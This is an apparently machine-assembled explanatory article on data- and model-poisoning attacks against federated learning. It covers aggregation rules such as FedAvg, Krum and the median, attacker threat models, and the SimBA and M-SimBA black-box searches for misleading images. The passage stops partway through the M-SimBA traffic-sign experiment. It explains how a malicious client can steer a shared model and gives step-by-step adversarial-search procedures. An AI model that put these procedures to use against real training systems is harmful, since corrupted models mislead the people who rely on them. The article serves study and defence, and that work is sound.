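# Data-poisoning and model-poisoning attacks on federated learning, including the black-box attack M-SimBA

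## How federated learning works and where it can be poisoned

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the clients that hold it, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the result to a central server, which merges the results into a shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for data such as the text and photographs on people's phones. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists Google's keyboard Gboard (next-word prediction), Apple's Siri (speech recognition) and the Chinese bank WeBank (credit risk) as users of federated learning.

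Because the data never leaves the clients, the server cannot check what a client trained on, or whether it trained at all. In a poisoning attack, a malicious client exploits this by corrupting its contribution so that the shared model makes mistakes. It can mislabel its examples, alter the examples themselves, or make up the numbers it sends. One way to produce the altered examples is M-SimBA (Modified Simple Black-box Attack), which finds misleading inputs by repeatedly querying a model.

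McMahan and colleagues noted that some clients might "send corrupted updates" but put the problem outside the scope of their paper. They also pointed out that the server does not need to know which client sent an update, so clients could send updates through an anonymising network such as Tor. This helps privacy, but it also prevents the server from recording which clients sent corrupted updates.

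### One training round

Training proceeds in rounds, and each round has four steps.

1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current parameters $w_t$ of the global model.
2. Each chosen client $k$ copies these parameters into a local model and trains it on its own $n_k$ examples. It takes a small batch of examples, computes the direction in which the parameters should move to reduce the error on that batch (the gradient, with its sign reversed), moves them a small step that way, and repeats. It may go through its data several times.
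3. The client sends its update to the server.
4. The server combines the updates by its aggregation rule into a new global model, and the next round begins.

The standard aggregation rule is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg, a mean that weights each client by how much data it has:

$$w_{t+1}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,w^k_{t+1},\qquad n=\sum_k n_k$$

Here $w^k_{t+1}$ stands for the parameters of client $k$ after local training, and the sum runs over the clients in the round. Shejwalkar and colleagues instead write the update as the client's new parameters minus the global parameters it received. The server combines these differences, scales the result by its own learning rate, and adds it to the old model. With a server learning rate of 1 and the same aggregation weights, the two versions give the same model.

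McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition networks, each on a different set of 600 images, and averaged their parameters. The average was a bad model when the two networks started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it had a lower error on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg relies on this second result by starting every client in a round from the same $w_t$.

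Now take a model with a single parameter and three clients. A has 600 examples, B has 300 and C has 100, so their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After honest training A sends 0.50, B sends 0.60 and C sends 0.40. The new global parameter is

$$0.6(0.50)+0.3(0.60)+0.1(0.40)=0.52$$

Suppose that C is malicious and wants the result to be −1. A and B together contribute 0.48, so C, which holds only a tenth of the data, can force this result by sending $(-1-0.48)/0.1=-14.8$. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved more generally that if the server combines updates by any weighted sum with non-zero weights, one client can make the sum equal any vector it chooses. A client with a smaller weight only has to send larger numbers. The proof assumes that the attacker knows exactly what the other clients send. Without that knowledge, C could still push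 the parameter a long way down but could not hit −1 exactly.

### Two points of attack

C could corrupt the data before step 2 and then run the normal training program, which is data poisoning, or tamper with the update before step 3, which is model poisoning. The table continues the example, with invented but plausible figures for what training on bad data would produce.

| What C does | C sends | C's weight | New global parameter |
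|---|---|---|---|
| Trains honestly | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Mislabels its 100 examples, then trains normally | −0.40 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Adds 9,000 made-up examples, also mislabelled, then trains normally | −0.40 | 0.91 | −0.32 |
| Makes up its update | −14.8 | 0.10 | −1.00 |

A data poisoner can only send updates that the training program produces from some dataset, which limits how far it can move the shared model, although a client that can invent examples can also raise its weight in the average. A model poisoner has no such limit. Data poisoning is much easier to carry out, though, because the attacker only has to change the files that the training program reads, rather than take over the program or the message it sends.

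In *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Sagar, Li and colleagues (2023) use the standard abbreviations DPA (data poisoning attack) and MPA (model poisoning attack). They add that DPA can be counted as a subset of MPA, since bad data leads to a bad update. This is right from the server's side, because the server receives only the update, but it leaves out the difference in what the attacker must control.

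Some attacks fall between data poisoning and model poisoning. A client can leave its data alone and change training settings such as the learning rate or the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces). *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences, classes such changes as model poisoning. It calls attacks "hybrid" if they corrupt both the data and either the training or the update.

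DPA and MPA each name a class of attacks, not a specific algorithm. Of the benchmark's 15 attacks, eight are MPAs, which range from sending random noise to searching for an update that a particular defence will accept. The two pure DPAs are label flipping and BadNets, which plants a visible trigger in training images. Even label flipping has several versions, because the client can replace a label at random, by a formula, or always with the same wrong class. A row marked only "DPA" in a table of results therefore does not identify the attack, and a reader cannot compare it with a "DPA" row in another paper.

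### Poisoning and evasion, untargeted and targeted attacks

Poisoning changes the model during training. In an evasion attack, which happens after training, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and alters an input, often so slightly that a person would not notice, to make the model misclassify it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes the same distinction. According to the taxonomy, data poisoning applies to every kind of machine learning, while model poisoning is most common in federated learning, where clients send in updates, and in attacks on the software supply chain.

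M-SimBA searches for inputs that mislead a model, which is by itself an evasion method. The inputs it finds poison a model only if a client trains on them.

Poisoning attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack lowers accuracy across inputs in general. A targeted attack causes particular errors, such as misclassifying ten chosen images or one class, and may barely change overall accuracy. A backdoor is a targeted attack that makes the model err on inputs with a certain feature or trigger, such as a sticker on a stop sign.

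Both data poisoning and model poisoning can be targeted or untargeted. Most of the model-poisoning attacks that Zhang and colleagues collected are untargeted, and most of their data-poisoning and hybrid attacks are targeted, but this pattern reflects what researchers have chosen to study. Label flipping, for example, can be used in either a targeted or an untargeted attack.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how easy untargeted attacks are to notice. Vassilev and colleagues call them usually detectable because they cause a large drop in standard performance measures. Shejwalkar and colleagues chose to study them partly because they can go undetected for a long time. Detection probably depends on the size of the drop. Anyone with a test set will see a collapse, but they could assume that a model that lost only a point or two was just mediocre.

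### Rules that limit outlying updates

Much of the research on defences uses the term "Byzantine" for malicious clients. The word comes from distributed computing, where it describes a machine that may send arbitrary messages because of a fault or malice. The usual defence is to replace the weighted mean with a rule that limits the effect of a few extreme updates. Three such rules recur in poisoning experiments.

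**Krum**, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, keeps a single update and discards the rest. With $K$ clients, of whom the server assumes that up to $f$ are malicious, Krum gives each update $V_i$ a score

$$s(i)=\sum_{j}\lVert V_i-V_j\rVert^2$$

where the sum runs over the $K-f-2$ updates closest to $V_i$, and it keeps the update with the lowest score. The guarantee requires $K>2f+2$, so even one attacker calls for at least five clients.

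**The coordinate-wise median** takes the middle of the clients' values for each parameter separately. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) formally define it in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* and analyse how well training works with it. If most clients are honest, the result for each parameter lies within the range of the honest clients' values.

**The coordinate-wise trimmed mean**, from the same paper, also works on each parameter separately. The server removes a fixed fraction $\beta$ of the largest values and the same fraction of the smallest, then averages the rest. To remove every malicious value wherever it lies, $\beta$ must be at least the share of clients that are malicious, and the server has to guess that share.

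Suppose four honest clients send 0.40, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, and a malicious one sends −14.8. The unweighted mean is −2.55. The median is 0.50. The trimmed mean, with one value cut from each end, is 0.48. Krum scores each value by its distance to its two nearest neighbours and picks 0.55. The median, trimmed mean and Krum all come close to the honest mean of 0.51. None of the three uses the number of examples a client reports, so C would gain no extra weight by inventing 9,000 examples.

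Krum has to score each update only by its distances to its near neighbours. If it counted the distances to all the other updates, two attackers could defeat it by working together. One would send a vector so remote that it shifts the centre of the whole group, and the other would send exactly that shifted centre, which Krum would then select.

An aggregate can stay within the range of honest values and still move the model in the wrong direction. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with three honest values, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two malicious ones, −4 and −2. The honest mean is 0.1, but the median of all five values is −0.1, which has the wrong sign even though an honest client sent it. The malicious values were not selected themselves, but they shifted the median from 0.1 to −0.1.

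How much this matters depends on how far apart the honest updates lie. If they were all identical, the median would be exact. Yin and colleagues work out the cost for $K$ clients that each hold $s$ examples from one common distribution, with a share $\alpha$ of the clients malicious. For strongly convex losses, roughly those shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, no method can bring the error below the order of

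$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{sK}}$$

and training with the trimmed mean reaches this order, up to logarithmic factors. Recruiting more clients shrinks only the part with $K$ in it. The part that the attackers cause, $\alpha/\sqrt{s}$, falls only if each client has more data or fewer clients are malicious.

### Why honest clients can look like outliers

That analysis assumes IID (independent and identically distributed) data, meaning that every client draws its data from the same distribution. The proof for Krum makes the same assumption and also needs the spread of the honest updates to be small compared with the length of the true gradient. Federated data is mostly non-IID. When McMahan and colleagues introduced federated learning, they noted that the data on a phone reflects one user and so does not represent the population.

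Honest clients with different data send different updates. A phone whose owner writes in an uncommon dialect will send an update far from the others, and the server cannot distinguish it from an attacker's update by distance alone. A rule that discards outliers to remove attackers will therefore also discard an honest update from the only client with that kind of data.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, illustrate the problem with a toy case. An odd number of clients each hold the value +1 or −1, in nearly equal numbers. The true mean is about 0, but Krum and the median both return +1 or −1, even with no attacker. The same problem appeared in training, with 20 clients, no attacker, and a set of handwritten digits in which each digit was rarer than the one before. Accuracy under the median fell from 97.7% with IID data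 to 80.4% with non-IID data, while the plain mean stayed at 98.8%. The models trained with the robust rules had learned only the most common digits. Larger batches don't help, because they reduce the random noise in each client's update but not the differences between the clients' data.

The remedy in that paper is bucketing. The server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups, and applies Krum or the median to the group averages. In the toy case with many clients and groups of two, about half of the groups contain one +1 and one −1 and average to 0, so the median moves to 0. However, one malicious client spoils its whole group. If five of 25 clients are malicious, they send 20% of the updates but can spoil five of the 13 groups, or 38%.

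*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) still describes Krum and the median as rules that typically need IID data. According to the paper, both bucketing and a related method, which averages each update with its nearest neighbours, improve results on non-IID data, but they add computation and can lower the share of attackers that a rule withstands.

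## What an attacker can know about the server

Client C in the example above could force the new parameter to exactly −1 only because it knew what A and B would send. Other attacks depend on knowing the current global model or the rule the server uses to combine updates. Papers often group all of this as knowledge of "the server" or "the model", but an attacker can know one of these things without knowing the others.

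### What a client can find out

An attacker can most easily obtain the global model's parameters, because the server sends them to every client it chooses for a round. The training program holds them in the device's memory, where anyone with full control of the device can copy them. For this reason, two surveys, *From Distributed Machine Learning To Federated Learning* (2020) and *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning* (2021), classify most attacks on federated learning as white-box, meaning the attacker can inspect the model's internals.

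The attacker's copy of the model may be out of date, depending on the kind of system. In cross-silo federated learning, the clients are at most about a hundred organisations, such as banks, and all of them take part in every round. In cross-device federated learning, the clients are thousands to billions of phones or similar devices. The server picks only a small fraction of them each round, so a given phone may take part once or never. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) therefore has a separate category, stale white-box access, for an attacker who has only seen the model from some earlier round. An attacker would need many devices to see the current model in most rounds of cross-device training.

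An attacker who has the model can compute its predictions, and one who does not might try querying the app that uses it. If the app's model is an earlier release from the same training process, it should share many of the current model's weaknesses, and the attacker could use it as a surrogate. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that querying reveals nothing, because the model a device uses for predictions is not the one it is helping to train, but this seems too strong. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025), which deals with models that keep adapting after deployment, includes an attack through a surrogate trained to imitate the hidden model. The attack worked, though it did less damage than one with full access to the parameters.

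The architecture (the number, type and size of the model's layers) comes with the training program, so an attacker can recover it by reverse-engineering the app. The attacker has to keep doing this because operators often change what they train. An attacker who only edits the data files on a phone may have to guess the architecture.

The aggregation rule is harder for an attacker to discover, because it runs on the server and clients do not need it to train. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022) calls it unrealistic to assume that attackers know the rule. *XFED* (2026) describes a model-poisoning attack that does not require this knowledge. The attacker has only its own data, its own training code and the global models it receives.

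Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the server's aggregation rule. An attacker could easily have guessed it at the time, because plain averaging was the only rule that deployed systems used. If the rule is harder to guess, an attacker can try attacks designed for different rules and see which does the most harm, as Zhao, Xie and colleagues point out in *Understanding Byzantine Robustness in Federated Learning with A Black-box Server* (2024). In some of the attacks in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, an attacker who doesn't know the rule assumes one at random.

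According to Zhang and colleagues, an attacker can learn about other clients' updates by eavesdropping or by collusion. Encrypted connections make eavesdropping difficult, and collusion reveals only what the attacker's own clients would honestly have sent, so the attacker has to estimate the other updates from those. In the threat model of *FLAegis* (2025), a defence, malicious clients can likewise see each other's updates but not those of honest clients. Daly, Xiao and colleagues explain in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) that Google's earlier federated system also used a cryptographic protocol, Secure Aggregation, to limit what even the server could see of each upload.

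None of this hides the total. In the example, an honest C that takes part in the next round receives the new parameter, 0.52. It subtracts its own contribution, $0.1\times0.40=0.04$, and finds that A and B together contributed 0.48. C must know that the server averages and what weight it uses, and C learns only about the previous round. But if the model changes slowly, that round is a fair guide to the next one.

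The server doesn't send its own data to clients, so a client has no ordinary way to get it. The server may use this data to measure accuracy, and some defences also rely on it. FLTrust, one of the defences in the benchmark, trains a model on a small clean dataset at the server and gives more weight to client updates that point in the same direction as the server's update. An attacker without that dataset can only estimate how much weight its update will receive. Experiments often use public datasets, such as the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs, for which an attacker could easily find similar images, but a company's private test data might be much harder to imitate.

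### The 2022 classification of attackers

Shejwalkar and colleagues classify attackers by their objective, knowledge and capability. The objective combines three choices: whether to disrupt the service for ordinary users or get a crafted input past the model, whether to affect most inputs or a chosen few, and whether to cause one particular wrong answer or any wrong answer. In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to disrupt the service by causing wrong answers of any kind on most inputs.

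Attackers differ in what they know about the global model and the clients' data. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and predictions whenever the server chooses at least one of the attacker's clients, while a nobox attacker knows neither. An attacker may see the data of every client or only of the clients it has compromised. The paper considers only the second case, because nobody could realistically read the data on all clients.

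Capability covers what the attacker can change and how often. The attacker can either poison data or break into the device and manipulate updates. An attack is offline if the attacker poisons its clients once, before training begins, and online if it keeps adapting the poison during training. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* calls these attacks static and dynamic, and adds that adapting is of little use to a client that takes part only once.

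For untargeted attacks, this leaves eight combinations. Shejwalkar and colleagues accept two of them as realistic.

| What the attacker changes | Global model | Timing | Verdict in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | Nobox | Offline | Contradictory: whoever controls the updates also has the model |
| Updates | Nobox | Online | Contradictory, for the same reason |
| Updates | White-box | Offline | Unreasonable: the attacker could adapt and do more damage |
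| Updates | White-box | Online | Realistic |
| Data | Nobox | Offline | Realistic |
| Data | Nobox | Online | Impractical: the attacker cannot adapt to a model it cannot see |
| Data | White-box | Offline | Unreasonable: the attacker could manipulate updates instead |
| Data | White-box | Online | Unreasonable, for the same reason |

The paper's text and its table use the labels "T4" and "T5" in opposite ways for the two realistic combinations, so it is safer to name the combinations in words.

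The two attackers differ mainly in how much money and effort they need. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a nobox offline data poisoner, which only has to change files, could compromise up to about 0.1% of the clients in a large system. They put the limit at about 0.01% for a white-box online model poisoner, which has to break into every device it uses. Such an attacker might buy phones at about $25 each, remove their protections, and then keep its malicious code working as the app changes. The estimates come from earlier surveys and discussions with experts, not from counts of real attacks.

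"Nobox" describes only the attacker's view of the global model. The nobox attacker in the paper knows the aggregation rule. In some of the experiments it also knows the architecture, although one of the paper's definitions rules out knowing the architecture. Results for this attacker therefore don't show what an attacker with no information about the server could do.

It also seems too hasty to reject white-box data poisoning. An attacker could break into one phone, copy the global model from it, and use the copy to design bad data for thousands of other phones where it can change files but not software. It could manipulate updates directly only on the first phone. Its copy would usually be out of date, because the server would rarely choose that phone, but even an old copy could be better than a surrogate built from scratch.

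The case against nobox online poisoning holds only if the attacker gets no feedback during training. *Precision Guided Approach to Mitigate Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kumar, Mohan and Machiry, 2024) assumes an attacker who cannot see the global model but can query the local model on its own device and adapt its data accordingly. The paper calls this attacker nobox and online and describes its threat model as the most realistic one, although the 2022 classification it cites for these terms calls the combination impractical. In ordinary federated learning, the local model starts each round as a copy of the global model, so its predictions reveal a good deal about the global model.

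### Hiding the model from the device's owner

Kumar and colleagues rely on a trusted execution environment to explain why the owner of a device cannot read the model on it. This is a protected part of the device whose code and memory the owner can neither alter nor read. Encrypting the connection would not be enough, because the client must decrypt the model to train it. The hardware can also perform remote attestation, which means proving to another computer, such as the server, which program it is running.

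1. The device proves that the approved training program is running in its protected part.
2. The server encrypts the global model so that only this protected program can decrypt it.
3. The program trains on the client's data and encrypts the update before it leaves the protected part.

If a client trains inside a protected environment, its owner cannot copy the model's parameters or make up an update. According to Daly and colleagues, Intel's OpenFL system uses these environments to keep the model secret as intellectual property and to let the server check what code a client ran before accepting its update. But the owner still supplies the training data. If the protected program also returns predictions, the owner can query the model too, as Kumar and colleagues assume.

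*SecFL* (Quoc and Fetzer, 2021) describes a system that runs both local and global training in protected environments and lets clients check each other's computations. It concludes that attestation can detect all malicious clients. Attestation does detect clients that change the program, but a client that runs the approved program on mislabelled examples passes every check, because attestation covers the code and not the accuracy of the data. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* suggests extending the proof to the data, so that a phone would attest that it computed its update from pictures taken by its own camera. That would stop an attacker from using edited image files, but the attacker could still point the camera at something misleading or give the picture a false label.

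Phones also have limited memory for protected computation. *Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone* (2022) uses TrustZone, the protected environment on ARM processors, to stop clients from extracting private information from gradients. One difficulty it lists is that TrustZone usually gives a program little secure memory. A large model may not fit, and if only some of its layers run inside TrustZone, the phone's owner can read the others. A study that assumes the global model is hidden on ordinary phones therefore assumes hardware and software that many deployments may lack.

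Google has since moved training for its Gboard keyboard off the phone. In the production system that Daly and colleagues describe, phones encrypt their training data and upload it, and trusted execution environments on Google's servers do the training. Google still calls this federated learning, under a broader definition it proposed in 2024, although clients no longer compute updates. An attacker who owns a phone has no model in training to read and no update to manipulate, but can presumably still upload false data. A nobox data poisoner is therefore a natural threat model, even though the phone needs no special hardware. The secrecy still depends on the server's hardware, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current trusted execution environments have known security limitations.

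The same system makes the aggregation rule easier to learn. To let outsiders check the system's privacy guarantees, Google publishes the programs that may process the uploaded data. An attacker can also read these programs and probably learn how the server combines contributions, although the operator can load some settings privately when the program runs.

### What "black-box" refers to

Zhao and colleagues study the reverse case. Their "black-box server" hides its aggregation rule but still sends the latest global model to the clients it selects. Other papers use "black-box" to mean that the model is hidden, and they differ on what the attacker can do with it.

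| Source | What a black-box attacker cannot see | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning* | The model's inner computation and the training procedure | Query the model with any input |
| *From Distributed Machine Learning To Federated Learning* | The model's parameters | Not specified |
| *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* | The model's parameters, before or during the attack | Possibly see inputs with their outputs |
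| Kumar and colleagues | The global model's parameters and predictions | Query the local model on a compromised client |
| Zhao and colleagues | The aggregation rule | Read the global model when selected |

The attacker in *XFED* is white-box in the 2022 classification because it reads the global model, but it also faces a black-box server in Zhao and colleagues' sense because it does not know the aggregation rule.

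General machine-learning definitions do not fit federated learning well either. In the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, parameters and training dataset. No client in federated learning has the whole training dataset, so even a bank that receives the global model in every round would count as grey-box, the survey's term for partial knowledge. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* instead calls an attack white-box if the attacker knows what a client normally knows.

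The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues mostly avoids the problem by recording separately whether an attack needs the training data, the training process, the honest updates, the other malicious updates and the defence. It has no column for the global model, probably because every client in its experiments takes part in every round and so receives the model. It calls attacks that use information from other clients "omniscient", even though the attacker may know only a few honest updates. It uses "black boxes" to mean that early attacks changed an update without considering what its individual parameters do. This describes the attack's method, and the attacker may well have been able to read every parameter. Kumar and colleagues likewise call their defence black-box because it needs no information about the model or the task.

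Researchers who design defences have good reason to assume a white-box attacker. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* points out that a defence that works against someone who can see the model and send any update also works against weaker attackers. However, an attack that succeeds when the attacker can see the model may fail when the attacker can't.

SimBA, the method that M-SimBA modifies, is "black-box" in the sense that the attacker queries a model for the probability it gives each class and does not need its parameters. When a paper describes M-SimBA as a black-box attack on federated learning, the reader still has to check which model the attacker queries.

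## How SimBA and M-SimBA search for a misleading input

An image classifier usually gives every class a probability and predicts the class with the highest one. An attacker who has the classifier's parameters can calculate which small change to an image would lower the probability of the correct class fastest. Without the parameters, an attacker can make a small random change, send the altered image to the classifier and look at the new probabilities. SimBA, introduced in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019), repeats this process until the classifier gets the image wrong. M-SimBA uses the same trial and error but decides which changes to keep with a different test.

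### SimBA step by step

The attacker needs an image $x$ that the classifier correctly labels as class $y$, a step size $\epsilon$, and a set $Q$ of directions. A direction is a pattern of changes to the image, and the simplest one changes one colour value of one pixel. The set is orthonormal, meaning every direction has length 1 and any two are perpendicular.

1. The attacker sends the clean image to the classifier and notes the probability of $y$.
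2. It picks at random a direction $q$ that it has not used yet, adds $\epsilon q$ to the image, and queries the classifier again.
3. If the probability of $y$ has fallen, it keeps the change.
4. If not, it subtracts $\epsilon q$ instead, queries again, and keeps that change if the probability has fallen.
5. If neither change lowers the probability, it drops $q$ and leaves the image as it was.
6. It goes back to step 2, starting from the image as altered so far, until the classifier predicts another class or the queries run out.

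Random directions work because the probability changes almost linearly over a small step. If adding $\epsilon q$ raises the probability, subtracting it will usually lower it. Guo and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50, an image classifier, and found that 73% of single-pixel directions lowered the probability when either added or subtracted. The attack took 1.4 to 1.5 queries per step on average, so the first try must have worked a little more than half the time.

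SimBA does not work on a classifier that returns only a label, because nearly every trial would return the same label as the one before, and the attacker could not tell which changes helped. A service that heavily rounds its probabilities would cause a milder form of the same problem.

### How large the total change can get

Suppose the attacker has kept $T$ changes. Their sum is

$$\delta_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t q_t,\qquad \alpha_t\in\{\epsilon,-\epsilon\}$$

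and its squared length is

$$\lVert\delta_T\rVert_2^2=\sum_{t}\sum_{s}\alpha_t\alpha_s\,(q_t\cdot q_s)=\sum_t\alpha_t^2=T\epsilon^2$$

The double sum reduces to its $t=s$ terms because $q_t\cdot q_s$ is 1 when $t=s$ and 0 otherwise. The total change therefore has length exactly $\sqrt{T}\,\epsilon$. If $T$ also counts the directions the attacker tried and dropped, $\sqrt{T}\,\epsilon$ is an upper limit on the length.

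With $\epsilon=0.2$, a hundred accepted steps give a change of length 2. A hundred steps in the same direction would give a length of 20, which is why SimBA never reuses a direction. An attacker who halves the step size can take four times as many steps for the same total length, but needs more queries.

The formula limits the length of the whole change but not the change to any one pixel. If colour values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, a step of 0.2 changes one value by a fifth of its range. Guo and colleagues describe the result as sparse but sharp differences scattered over an otherwise unchanged image.

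### Pixels, cosine waves and the 2019 results

Guo and colleagues also tried a second set of directions, taken from the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes an image as a sum of cosine waves. Each direction is one wave, so a step changes the whole image slightly. The attacker starts with the lowest eighth of the frequencies, which are the broad, smooth waves, and adds higher ones only if those run out. For 98% of these directions, either adding or subtracting the wave lowered the probability of the correct class, and the probability fell faster than it did with single pixels.

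The main experiment used a ResNet-50 and 1,000 ImageNet photographs that it had classified correctly. ImageNet has 1,000 classes. The step size was 0.2.

| Attack | Output it needs | Average queries | Average length of change | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA, pixels | Probabilities | 1,665 | 3.98 | 98.6% |
| SimBA, cosine waves | Probabilities | 1,283 | 3.06 | 97.8% |
| Bandits-TD | Probabilities | 5,251 | 5.00 | 80.5% |
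| QL-attack | Probabilities | 28,174 | 8.27 | 85.4% |
| LFBA | Label only | 30,000 | 6.34 | 100% |
| Boundary attack | Label only | 123,407 | 5.98 | 100% |

The paper's text gives 1,232 queries for the cosine version, but its table gives 1,283. The medians were lower, at 944 queries for pixels and 582 for cosine waves, because a few hard images raise the averages. An average length of 3.98 corresponds to about 400 accepted steps, while an image for ResNet-50 normally has about 150,000 colour values.

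The cosine version was faster on most images but failed on a few, because the low frequencies sometimes contain no misleading change that the search can find. Searching over pixels gives more options. The results were similar when the attacker targeted one wrong class, chosen at random. In that case, SimBA keeps a step if it raises the probability of that class. The pixel version succeeded on every image, with a median of 7,038 queries. The cosine version had a median of 4,854 queries but failed on about 2.5% of images even after 60,000.

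SimBA can also work with a partial list of scores, as long as the list includes the scores used in the search. Guo and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned a list of the top concepts in an image with a score for each. Because the service did not score every possible label, they changed the attacker's goal to pushing the three original top concepts off the top of the list. The attacker kept a step if it lowered the highest of those three scores. This worked on about 70% of 50 images within 5,000 queries, which cost $7.50 per image at the time. On one photograph of camera equipment, the top labels became "Weapon" and "Gun".

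### What M-SimBA changes

Kumar, Vishnu and colleagues (2021) found that SimBA took too many iterations, so they proposed M-SimBA in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicle Technology*. SimBA only lowers the probability of the correct class, while M-SimBA raises the probability of the most confused class, which is the wrong class with the highest probability.

1. The attacker queries the classifier with the clean image and checks the probability of the original class.
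2. It draws a random pattern of changes and adds it to the image.
3. It queries the classifier and looks at the probability of the most confused class.
4. If that probability has not risen, it subtracts the pattern instead and queries again.
5. If neither change raises the probability, it draws a new random pattern, and it repeats the process "until convergence".

The paper calls the random patterns "gradients", although the attacker never computes a gradient. It also describes the rule as minimising the loss of the most confused class, which means raising that class's probability.

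SimBA tracks the probability of the correct class, whereas M-SimBA tracks the highest probability among the wrong classes. As long as the classifier is still right, that is the second-highest probability overall, so an attacker could run either search against a service that returns only its top two classes and their scores.

Kumar, Vishnu and colleagues do not specify whether the attacker picks the most confused class once, from the clean image, or picks it again after every step. This choice can affect whether the attacker accepts a step. Suppose the correct class has a probability of 0.70 and two wrong classes, B and C, have 0.20 and 0.10. A step then changes these to 0.60, 0.18 and 0.22. An attacker who picked B at the start rejects the step, because B's probability fell. An attacker who picks again after every step accepts it, because the highest wrong-class probability rose from 0.20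 for B to 0.22 for C.

A later paper with the same first author, *Revamping Federated Learning Security from a Defender's Perspective* (Kumar, Mitra and Mohan, 2024), does specify this in its supplement. Its pseudocode for M-SimBA finds the highest wrong-class probability afresh on every pass, whichever class it belongs to, and rejects any change whose length exceeds a set threshold. The 2021 experiments may have worked differently. The pseudocode also can't be an exact record of a working program, because it always adds the current pattern to the original image. If a pattern raises the score without changing the prediction, the next pass tries the same image again, gets the same score, and the loop never ends. The real program presumably added each new pattern to the image as altered so far.

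SimBA's limit on the total change doesn't automatically apply to M-SimBA, because its derivation requires directions of length 1 that are exactly perpendicular, and Kumar, Vishnu and colleagues describe M-SimBA's patterns only as random. Random directions in an image with tens of thousands of values are very nearly perpendicular, so the total would probably still grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps. But without the length of each pattern, readers can't calculate the total from the number of steps.

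### The same steps under both rules

Both searches succeed when some wrong class becomes more probable than the correct one. Success therefore depends on the gap between the probabilities of the correct class and the most probable wrong class, which researchers call the margin, but each rule checks only one of those two probabilities. The table starts from the probabilities above and shows four possible steps. Both versions of M-SimBA, with a fixed class or a recomputed one, accept or reject the same steps.

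| Correct, B, C | SimBA | M-SimBA | Margin | Correct ÷ leading wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 (start) | | | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| 0.62, 0.19, 0.19 | Accepts | Rejects | 0.43 | 3.26 |
| 0.71, 0.23, 0.06 | Rejects | Accepts | 0.48 | 3.09 |
| 0.68, 0.16, 0.16 | Accepts | Rejects | 0.52 | 4.25 |
| 0.78, 0.21, 0.01 | Rejects | Accepts | 0.57 | 3.71 |

The step to (0.62, 0.19, 0.19) lowers the correct class by 0.08 and B by 0.01, and raises C by 0.09. The margin shrinks from 0.50 to 0.43, so the attacker should want this step, but M-SimBA rejects it because neither wrong class is above 0.20. The step to (0.71, 0.23, 0.06) lowers C by 0.04 and raises B by 0.03, which narrows the margin from 0.50 to 0.48. SimBA rejects this step because the correct class rises by 0.01.

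Each rule also accepts some steps that move the model away from a wrong prediction. SimBA accepts (0.68, 0.16, 0.16), in which the correct class's probability falls by 0.02 but that of B, the most likely wrong class, falls by 0.04. M-SimBA accepts (0.78, 0.21, 0.01), in which B's probability rises by 0.01 but the correct class's rises by 0.08.

With only two classes, the two rules are identical, because whatever probability one class loses the other gains. With more classes, the rules can differ more. SimBA may spread the probability it takes from the correct class over dozens of wrong classes, none of which comes close to overtaking it. With 43 classes, the correct class could in principle still have the highest probability at just above 1/43, or about 2.3%. M-SimBA concentrates on raising one wrong class, and the prediction is certain to be wrong once a single wrong class passes 50%. But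 it may keep trying to raise a class that started out second and is hard to raise any further, particularly if it settled on that class at the start.

An attacker who can see the probabilities of both classes doesn't have to choose between the rules. It could accept a step whenever the margin shrinks, which would accept both useful steps in the table and reject both harmful ones. It could also use the ratio in the last column, which would accept and reject the same steps but rank the two useful ones in the opposite order.

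### The traffic-sign experiment

Kumar, Vishnu and colleagues tested M-SimBA on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has about 39,000 training images and 12,000 test images of signs in 43 classes. They attacked a small convolutional network with two layers, which took images of 150 by 150 pixels and correctly classified 96% of unaltered ones.

M-SimBA was compared with SimBA and with transferred projected gradient descent (T-PGD), which doesn't query the target. In T-PGD, the attacker alters an image step by step, using the gradients of a surrogate model, here another two-layer network with 94% accuracy. The attacker then sends the altered image to the target, hoping it will mislead that model too.

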